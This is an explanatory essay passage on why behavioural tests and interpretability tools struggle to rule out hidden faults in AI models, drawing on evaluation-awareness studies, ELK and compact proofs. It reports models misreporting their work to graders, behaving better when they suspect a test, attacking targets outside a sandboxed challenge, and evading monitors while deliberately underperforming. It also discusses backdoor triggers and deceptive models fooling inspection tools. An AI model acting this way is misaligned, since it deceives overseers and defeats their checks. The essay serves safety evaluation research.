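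Reviewers can also mark a test wrongly when a model's false account of its work sounds honest. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of an Anthropic model on tasks that offered a way to cheat. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. When peralice skimmed those runs, the model's account of its work sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. But the numbers the model described differed from the ones in its code. A reviewer who overruled the grader would have counted those runs as passes.

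### Clean records and claims of absence

Showing that a chatbot's failure rate is very low does not support a worst-case claim, such as that no secret phrase switches off its safeguards. If the phrase is ten random letters, there are about 140 trillion candidates, and ordinary users will almost never type the right one. The failure rate in ordinary use is then close to zero, even though the person who planted the phrase can trigger the fault at will.

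Bayes' rule gives a better account of what the tests contribute. It is a formula for updating the odds of a hypothesis, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Applied to a hidden fault, it reads

odds of a fault after the tests = odds before × P(clean record | fault) / P(clean record | no fault)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden fault, the odds are 1 to 9. If a faulty model would pass every test, as a sound model would, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. The reviewer should still think there is a 10% chance of a fault, whether the record contains a hundred tests or a million. Seth and Sankarapu base their case against behavioural assurance on this problem, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that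 never had it.

Passing tests that can expose the fault makes the fault less likely, but often not by much. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the tests have a 20% chance of catching a faulty model and never flag a sound one. A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8, which lowers the probability to 8.2%. If the tests had a 90% chance of catching the fault, a clean result would lower the probability to 1.1%.

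Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats are independent. Ten independent rounds of the 20% test, all clean, would reduce the reviewer's probability of a fault to 1.2%. But suppose a faulty model has a 70% chance of recognising the whole set as a test and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 70% chance of a clean record, so the reviewer's probability of a fault cannot fall below 7.2%, however many tests follow. Kaur similarly argues that if a model settles on one strategy once it has inferred that it is under test, all the results depend on that strategy, and more results add little.

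The same rule explains why tests are so informative about common failures. If a model never fails on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of 14. When the choice is between 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is 1.3, and when it is between a rate of around one in 100,000 and half that rate, the factor is barely above 1.

None of this gives the reviewer a starting probability. Nobody has a good count of how many released models contain hidden faults, so two reasonable reviewers may begin at 1% and 30%. If the likelihood ratio is close to 1, testing will leave them about as far apart as before.

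Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs can detect some planted faults. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that someone clever enough could always devise a better test.

### Models that recognise tests

The 70% chance of recognising a test was a made-up figure, but researchers have measured the ability itself, which they call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the highest scores among nine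 models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts with tools.

These scores probably overstate how often models recognise a test in ordinary testing, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit, though this assumes that the models answer honestly. Their real transcripts also came from public sources, which may differ from what any company's customers send.

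Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often unprompted mentions of being tested appear in it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, they appeared in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, given this high awareness and the mere three days it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

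Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". For a later version, Mythos 5.2, the company also looked at internal evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

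A model could recognise every test and behave the same anyway, so recognition undermines a test only if it changes the model's behaviour. The evidence that it does is mixed. peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, whereas its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, tentative. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a larger experiment, in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas along with a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Because the models in both experiments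 were told about the test or the monitoring, the results show what a model might do after recognising a test, but not how often it recognises one unaided. By contrast, Anthropic found only "modest behavioral effects" from Claude Opus 4.8's awareness of tests and grading.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that nobody can get hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute did not yet know whether this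 was so, and noted that models from other developers had attacked a real environment after wrongly calling parts of it simulated.

A test may therefore differ from real use in a way that matters for the 3/*n* bound, even if its subject and wording are realistic. If a model behaves differently when an input looks like a test, running more tests gives a more precise estimate only of how the model behaves in tests.

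### Better tests and monitoring after release

One way developers narrow this gap is to build tests from real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model produce that turn while another model simulated its tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To check realism, OpenAI had a model try to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

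Even so, references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning contained such a reference, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although this check can't rule out the effect of unexpressed awareness. The result is good evidence that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol on tasks like these, but OpenAI warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety among outside customers, who use the model differently.

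Statistics can also help with failures that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that keeps updating an upper limit on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. Testers can stop once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. This partly addresses the worry that led the pneumonia researchers to reject their neural networks. But the method assumes independent inputs from a single distribution, so the problems described above apply to it too.

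Testers can also try harder to bring out a fault, which they call elicitation. They might pressure the model over many turns, retrain it briefly, or use other models to attack it. Kaur points out that how informative a clean result is depends on how often the attacks succeed against sound models, as well as against faulty ones. If a set of attacks exposes 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, a clean result reduces a 10% probability of a fault to 1.2%. If the attacks wrongly flag 85% of sound models, the probability falls only to 6.9%.

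To estimate how often their tests catch a fault, testers need a model that they know has one, as in auditing games, where one team plants a fault for another to find. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Publishing it would help a reviewer a great deal. The rate could still overstate how well the tests work on the model under review, because that model may recognise tests better than the model with the known fault did, and a fault that arose in training may be harder to bring out than a planted one.

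Monitoring after release observes actual use, so it avoids the question of whether tests resemble use. OpenAI now monitors all external traffic in which Astra uses tools. Monitoring works well for faults that appear often and do limited harm each time, because the developer can correct them as they appear, but much less well for a fault that might appear once and do enormous damage. Monitors can also miss things. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately on tests, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks as well. Astra was following instructions in these cases, and in OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But a reviewer still can't conclude that a model has no faults because its monitors have raised no alarms.

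### Which claims testing can support

Testing is enough to support a claim about a model's average performance on a known population, provided that the tests are a random sample of real cases and someone can tell which answers are right. The sample can often be small. If a model reads 59 randomly chosen scans from a hospital without an error, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that it misreads at most 5% of that hospital's scans. For 90% confidence, about 45 scans are enough, and *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the same figure for a 5% limit in tests of simulated robots. If the model makes some errors, the same method applies but needs a larger sample.

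Tests can also support an upper limit on how often a model fails under changed conditions, if the claim names those conditions and the tests sample them. To extend the result to other conditions, a reviewer needs further tests or some reason to think the difference doesn't matter, even if the only difference is that the prompt leaves out one explanatory sentence.

Testing alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden fault or objective, even though some laws now seem to ask for such assurances. Defenders of testing reply that regulators accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices, which nobody can prove safe either. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products can face. Neither is yet true of advanced AI models. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their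 minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

That seems a fair standard. Until someone meets it, a reviewer can honestly report how many tests the model passed, what they covered, and how often the same tests detected the fault in a model known to have it. If a sound model and a faulty one would give the same answers to every test, a reviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as their internals or records of their training.

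## How much a reviewer needs to understand

A reviewer who looks inside a model has to decide when to stop. No reviewer can follow every calculation in a network with billions of weights, and often they don't need to. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that people can do without explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if real use has already validated the system well enough. One of their examples is software that sorts mail by postal code.

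"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanations are needed when a problem is incomplete, meaning that its formal statement leaves out something people care about. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can calculate, for example, how far off an estimate of a missile's position is likely to be. The neural networks trained to predict pneumonia deaths had an incomplete objective. They predicted who would die under existing care, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know the risk without that care. Training on more records would only have made the networks more precise about the wrong quantity.

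How much a reviewer must understand therefore depends on the safety claim and on what the tests do not cover. The table lists four degrees of understanding.

| What the reviewer knows | Claim this could support |
|---|---|
| How the model will answer | The model behaves in a stated way on a described range of inputs, with a known rate of exceptions |
| Which features decide the answer | The model relies on acceptable reasons, or does not rely on a named unacceptable one |
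| The mechanism, in enough detail for a proof | The model meets a formally stated standard on a stated set of inputs |
| Whatever the model knows that bears on the decision | The model has no information that would make the reviewer reject its output |

A reviewer can have one of these without the others. For instance, a reviewer might prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score but still be unable to predict most scores.

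### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is how well someone with an explanation can predict a model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tests of it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the output. The right answer is whatever the model produces, even if the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to work out what change to the input would produce a different one. Many later experiments reverse the second task: people see an altered input and predict the model's output.

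Predicting a model's output before running it tests an explanation of the model. A reviewer who can predict the answers to untried inputs can look for bad answers by reasoning from the explanation, which usually takes less work than trying inputs at random.

Suppose a reviewer learns from an explanation of one of the pneumonia networks that asthma lowers the predicted risk. In a forward test, the reviewer predicts that the network will give a patient with asthma a lower risk than a similar patient without it. In a counterfactual test, they predict that deleting asthma from the patient's record will raise the network's figure. If they are right about many patients, the explanation has captured what the network does with asthma. But the reviewer could get a perfect score while believing that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because these tests compare the reviewer's predictions with the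 network's output, not with what happens to patients.

The scores also need a baseline. If a network labels 11% of patients as high-risk, someone who always answers "low risk" will predict 89% of its outputs correctly without understanding anything. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by asking for each prediction twice. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's output, *x′* the altered input and *e* the explanation. The predictor P gives

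first answer = P(*x*, *y*, *x′*)

second answer = P(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*)

and the explanation gets credit only if the second answers are right more often than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design to test whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people.

People may disagree about what an explanation implies. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of an explanation that says one can settle whether one animal can outlive another by comparing their lifespans. Asked whether this reveals how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", some people said yes, and others said no because the explanation didn't give either lifespan. The experimenters therefore told people to make a prediction only if the explanation logically implied one, and scored explanations by

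precision = correct predictions / altered inputs for which the explanation implies an answer

An explanation that implied an answer for only one altered input could have 100% precision, so a reviewer can't judge an explanation by its precision without also knowing how many inputs it covers.

A reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation works. In user tests with more than 2,100 responses, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality didn't predict how much it helped them work out how the model's output would change when its input was changed.

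A reviewer who can predict a model's outputs can estimate a limit on how often their predictions are wrong. If they correctly predict 300 randomly chosen outputs in a row, their error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This evidence has the same limits as any other record with no observed errors, and the outputs they would mispredict could contain a hidden fault.

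### Judging the model's reasons

A reviewer who knows which features decide a model's output can ask whether they are good reasons for it. The answer depends on both the model and how people will use the output. For example, a reviewer can learn from studying a network that it lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma, but must also know what people will use the estimate for to judge whether it should.

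This degree of understanding exposed the asthma fault, although in the rule-based system and not in the networks. To find every fault like it in a network, a reviewer would have to examine combinations of inputs as well as single inputs. The 2015 pneumonia data had 46 inputs, which form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Caruana and colleagues could read their whole model because they restricted it to single inputs and some pairs. Most neural networks have no such restriction, so asthma might lower the predicted risk on average but raise it sharply for a particular group of smokers.

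A reviewer also has to choose between explaining one decision, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call local interpretability, and describing the patterns a model uses in general, which they call global interpretability. An applicant contesting a refusal needs a local explanation, but a reviewer needs a global one to say that a model is free of a bias, because even a thousand unobjectionable local explanations don't show how the model will decide the next case.

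An explanation that helps with prediction may not be the best one for finding bad reasons. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared types of explanation in simulations of several tasks. Faithful explanations, which match what the model computes, were best for detecting a forbidden feature. Explanations that change little between similar inputs were best for counterfactual simulation. Explanations that mention few features were best for forward simulation when the simulated user was short of time. A reviewer looking for a forbidden feature has reason to be wary of such short explanations, since they may leave the feature out.

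A claim about a model's reasons is useful as evidence only if it could turn out to be false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can help to evaluate models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, anyone with access to a network can test the claim that it lowers its estimate for patients with asthma by changing the asthma entry and checking whether the estimate falls, but the claim that it "has learned about respiratory disease" can't be tested until someone says what the network would do if it hadn't.

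Showing that a model uses a feature is much easier than showing that it doesn't. One good experiment can show that asthma affects the output. But deleting asthma from the data would not guarantee that its influence was gone, because a network could recover some of the same information from inhaler prescriptions, if the data included them. A reviewer can often support the claim that a model's main reasons are legitimate, or that a named feature has little effect on specified groups. To claim that no illegitimate reason ever decides an output, the reviewer would have to account for everything in the model that could affect that output.

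### Deriving a guarantee from the mechanism

A reviewer who understands how a model works in enough detail may be able to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each started from different random weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

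They wanted a guarantee of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*

A program calculates *b* from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that for any model of this design, the program's answer can't exceed the true accuracy. The complete proof is that argument plus a record of the program's run, so its length is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

**Checking every input.** A reviewer can find the model's exact accuracy without understanding it by running it on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. An input of *k* numbers with *v* possible values each has *v*ᵏ possibilities, so using eight numbers instead of four would give 281 trillion inputs. No one could run a chatbot on every possible prompt.

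Gross and colleagues then examined how the models found the largest number. In a transformer, a component called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 12, 25, 40, 39, then 40 gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets nearly all the rest, and 12 and 25 get almost none. The model then copies whatever it attends to, so 40 receives the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the parts of the attention calculation that depend on order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

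Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 25 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. The proof can therefore skip 12, 25, 40, 39 and check only simpler inputs that contain 40, end in 39 and have at most one other value, such as 12, 12, 40, 39 and 25, 25, 40, 39. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original. The last number needs separate treatment because the model produces its answer from that position. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. It loses almost five percentage points because it counts an input as a failure whenever one of the simpler inputs fails, even if the model gets the original right.

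Shorter proofs rely more heavily on the mechanism and avoid checking even the simpler inputs one by one. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. They also calculate the worst effect of different parts of the model separately and add the results. The best proof of this kind in the table takes about two million operations and guarantees 70.2%.

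| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring some links between parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part and limit the leftover error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models are the same in every row, and their actual accuracy is 99.92%. The guarantees differ because each proof must use the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a model adds *y* to a score and another subtracts *y*, where *y* is either 0 or 10. The total effect is always zero. A proof that uses the range of each part, but not the fact that they share the same *y*, must allow for the first part adding 0 while the second subtracts 10. This would lower the score by 10, which can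 never happen. The difference between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from a correction for this sort of mistake.

A reviewer can also use the guarantee to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning the explanation into a checking program, then measuring how high a guarantee the program gives and how much computation it takes. Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this works. Some of their proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for models that fit this assumption more closely. A plausible but inaccurate explanation would have given a lower guarantee.

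These proofs may be hard to extend to large models because small unexplained errors add up. If 10,000 steps each contribute an independent error of +1 or −1, the total will typically be around 100, because most of the errors cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny models. When they approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour might help, but a reviewer would no longer have a proof.

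Even a good guarantee may not be the one a reviewer needs. A 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 of the possible inputs uncertified, and a planted fault could affect only one of them. A proof also requires a formal standard, such as "output the largest number." "Send home only the patients who will be safe there" isn't a formal standard, because the hospital's records don't show who would have been safe. A proof that a pneumonia network ranked past patients accurately would have certified the network despite its fault.

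It would have been worth trying to prove the more modest property that adding asthma to a patient's record never lowers the predicted risk. The logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so checking the sign of the asthma weight is enough to prove or disprove this for every patient. If all 46 inputs were yes-or-no questions, that one check would cover 70 trillion possible records. The weight had the wrong sign, so attempting the proof would have exposed the fault immediately. A neural network has no similarly short proof unless someone finds one by studying its mechanism. With either model, the reviewer must first think to check asthma.

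### Knowing what the model knows

A reviewer can also be misled because the model has information that they lack. In this context, a model "knows" something if its activations carry the information and it affects the model's outputs. (The word implies nothing about consciousness.)

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls one version of this the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to judge the actions of an agent that knows something relevant the overseer doesn't. For example, a system rewarded for producing original pictures might copy an obscure drawing that the overseer has never seen, and the overseer would then reward plagiarism. *Informed oversight*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes one attempted solution, which is to show the overseer the agent's "thought processes" as well as the finished work. But this helps only if the overseer understands enough about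 how the agent works to make sense of them.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when an overseer knows enough. He starts by ascribing beliefs to the model, either by asking it questions or by assuming that it has a goal and working out which beliefs would explain its choices. For example, someone watching a chess program might conclude that it "believes" a certain line of play wins for black. Christiano allows any reasonable method, so the overseer has to match every set of beliefs that such a method might find.

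He then asks whether someone who could see both sets of beliefs would always go with the overseer's. Let X be any quantity, *x* the overseer's estimate of it and *y* the estimate ascribed to the model. The overseer dominates the model, roughly speaking, if a third party who knows both estimates would always expect

E[X | overseer estimates *x*, model estimates *y*] = *x*

An overseer is universal if they dominate any model they have to oversee, given resources that grow with the model's complexity.

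In the pneumonia case, suppose a reviewer puts an asthma patient's risk of dying at home at 20%, while a network puts it at 5%. If the reviewer knows that the network's figure is low because asthma patients in its data received intensive care, the public should believe the 20%. But if the network had detected something reassuring in this patient's blood tests that the reviewer had missed, a sensible person would move towards the network's figure, so the reviewer would not dominate the network.

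If developers searched through many possible programs and kept one that predicted well, its success is evidence that its patterns hold, even if no one understands them, so it isn't enough for a reviewer to ignore the patterns they can't explain. Christiano hopes that an idealised overseer could sometimes reach a model's conclusions by following its reasoning. Suppose a model relies on the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. The overseer can check how well this rule explains the training data, raise their confidence in it by Bayes' rule, and then draw the same conclusions. Following a network with billions of weights would be much harder, and Christiano doubts that any of the practical schemes he lists would be universal without further ideas.

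His definition also depends on who is judging. A company's engineers may be convinced that their overseer understands everything relevant, while a member of the public who knows other facts disagrees. A regulator who relied on this standard would have to say whose judgement counts.

### The camera in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents the problem as a puzzle about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks and machines, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera's picture and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many possible series of actions through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

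Some of those videos may be misleading. A complicated series of actions could end with a thief taking the diamond and a fake picture covering the camera. The predicted video would show a safe diamond, so people would approve the plan. But the predictor can forecast the fake picture correctly only if its calculations reflect the tampering somehow, so they contain information that is missing from the video and would change people's minds.

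Developers could try to solve this by adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They could train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer and hope that it answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would give the right answers in training. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor's calculations show has happened to the diamond. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers accordingly.

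| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes it | An empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the person's and changes weights only to reduce errors. The training data contains only situations like the first two, where neither reporter makes errors, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator. Adding situations like the third would make the problem worse, because the person would label the diamond safe and training would then penalise the direct translator for giving the correct answer.

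Training might still produce the direct translator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating this would be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. They considered richer training data and several ways of favouring honest reporters, and found a counterexample to each. Although these counterexamples are imagined and don't show that ordinary training would fail, they show that good answers in cases people can check don't prove honesty in cases they can't.

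The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discussed a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could rule out a pure human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. However, this might also reward a reporter whose answers varied with some hidden detail other than the diamond.

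Other researchers have looked for the missing information in the activations of real language models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns that reliably point to the truth even when the model's output is false. A probe can then turn these patterns into answers. If people train the probe only on cases they can check, they have the same reason to doubt that it works on other cases as they do with the reporter.

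With this degree of understanding, a reviewer could make the very strong claim that the model contains no information that would make people reject its output. But it might not have revealed the fault in the pneumonia model. A network could learn that asthma patients tended to survive but have no information about why. Perhaps only the hospital's doctors knew about the intensive care. Extracting all of a model's information helps when the reviewer lacks some of it, but a model can also be dangerous because its information is incomplete.

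### Understanding some parts and ruling out faults everywhere

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), separates two aims that people often run together. Best-case transparency means picking a part of a model and understanding it, as in "What does this component do?" Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, as in "Does any part of it do this?" To answer no, the reviewer has to establish that

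for every part of the model, and every way the parts combine, the fault is absent

The researchers rejected the pneumonia networks because they couldn't tell whether any input other than asthma lowered the predicted risk merely because it had led to better care. That is a worst-case question, whereas asking what the asthma input does is a best-case question.

Hubinger also distinguishes between inspecting a finished model and following its training. A reviewer who inspects the finished pneumonia network might find that asthma lowers the risk it predicts. Following the training might also show when this pattern appeared and which records produced it, which could lead the reviewer to ask how the hospital had treated those patients. Researchers have made some progress in following the training of language models. They found a stage at which these models develop components for continuing a repeated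 sequence, so that once "A B" has appeared, they predict "B" after a later "A".

Watching a model's training could matter more if the model might learn to deceive. Hubinger worries about a model that understands its training and behaves well to get through it. Such a model might evade inspection without knowing how the inspection tools work, for example by rarely "thinking" about deception or by planning to behave well until something very unusual happens. He compares this to a person learning to fool a lie detector. He suspects that the only realistic chance of catching such a model is to understand its training well enough to see the planning begin.

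Developers might also use what a tool finds to correct the model, and this can make the tool unreliable. In Hubinger's example, a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. The model may have stopped caring about coins, or it may have changed in a way that the tool can't detect. Hubinger calls a tool "robust-to-training" if it still gives correct answers after such training. In 2022 he judged progress towards such a tool to be essentially nonexistent. When a tool finds no problem, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer has already trained the model against that tool.

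### The case for worst-case understanding

The argument that hidden faults require worst-case understanding has three steps. First, a claim that a model has no hidden fault covers the entire model. Second, tests of the model's behaviour can't establish that claim, because the fault may appear only on inputs that testers can't produce. For example, a model could misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of some enormous number. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but the testers would have to find them first. Third, understanding most of the parts isn't enough, because the fault may be in the remaining parts or in how the parts work together.

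The argument seems valid as a point about proof, but it may set a standard that nobody can meet. Gross and colleagues studied models that only had to find the largest of four numbers, and they knew how the models did it. Even so, they could not prove more than 95.3% accuracy without checking every input. Hubinger himself regards worst-case transparency for deceptive models as extremely difficult. Tools that work only on honest models don't solve the problem, because a reviewer would first have to know that the model was honest.

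Hubinger suggests checking instead for something a deceptive model would need. If a model must plan far ahead to deceive its developers, a reviewer could rule out deception by showing that the model doesn't plan far ahead. This question is narrower, though still a worst-case one, and the answer depends on the assumption that deception requires such planning. Hubinger notes that a model might deceive without planning far ahead if it cooperated with later versions of itself.

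Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, and in late 2025 they proposed a more pragmatic approach. They advised researchers to choose problems that matter directly for safety, start with the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on tasks with a checkable result. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, soon defended the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks, partly because understanding the mechanism can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. The two sides disagree mainly about what research is likely to achieve, and a reviewer who has to decide this year must do so before that disagreement is resolved.

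When an imperfect tool finds no fault in a model, a hidden fault is less likely but still possible, just as it is when the model passes a behavioural test. That may be enough to approve a model that can do limited harm, but not one that could do a great deal. Either way, the reviewer needs evidence of how often the tool catches faulty models and how often it wrongly flags sound ones.

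## How interpretability tools turn a model's internals into evidence

A reviewer needs to know what an interpretability tool's output means before asking how often the tool is right. These tools produce heat maps, scores, lists of features or paragraphs of English, and people can easily read more into them than the underlying calculation supports. The most common mistake is to find information inside a model and conclude that the model uses it.

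### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution applies the gradient calculation from training to a finished model. It takes one input and one output number, such as a predicted risk, and calculates how fast the output would change if each part of the input, or each activation, alone rose slightly. People often display the resulting numbers, one per part, as a heat map over an image or a text.

Suppose that the last step of a small pneumonia network combines three activations, which track the patient's age (*a*), fever (*f*) and asthma (*s*):

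score = 2*a* + *f* − 2*s*

An older patient with a fever and no asthma has *a* = 0.8, *f* = 1 and *s* = 0, and scores 2.6. The three gradients are 2, 1 and −2. Multiplying each gradient by a change in its activation predicts how the score will move.

A patching test can check these predictions. The reviewer runs the network on a second patient, with *a* = 0.3, *f* = 0 and *s* = 1, copies one of that patient's activations into the first patient's run, and recalculates the score. The last two columns of the table repeat the exercise for a network whose output is capped at 1, making it min(1, 2*a* + *f* − 2*s*).

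| Activation copied | Gradient's prediction | Result of patching | Prediction with the ceiling | Result with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 0.8 → 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever, 1 → 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma, 0 → 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Without the ceiling, patching confirms every gradient-based prediction, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. With the ceiling, the first patient's output is 1 and stays at 1 when any activation changes slightly, so all three gradients are zero. A heat map of these gradients would show that no activation matters, which is wrong because copying the asthma activation lowers the output to 0.6.

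Patching one activation at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are patched together. With the ceiling, copying age alone or fever alone doesn't change the output, but copying both lowers it to 0.6.

A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. On the path from no asthma to asthma, the gradient is 0 for the first 80% and −2 for the rest, so the average is −0.4, which matches the effect of the patch. The result depends on where the path starts, so a reviewer should ask which starting point the developers used. Comparing several methods on one case also helps. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) shows heat maps of this kind beside the effects of removing words and patching activations in the same text.

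A plain gradient supports a claim about very small changes around one input. To claim that a model relies on a feature, someone has to make a larger change and measure what happens.

### Linear probes, and information the model may not use

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can read a model's activations. The reviewer collects activations for many inputs, attaches a yes-or-no label to each, and trains a weighted sum to predict the label:

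P(label is "yes") = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

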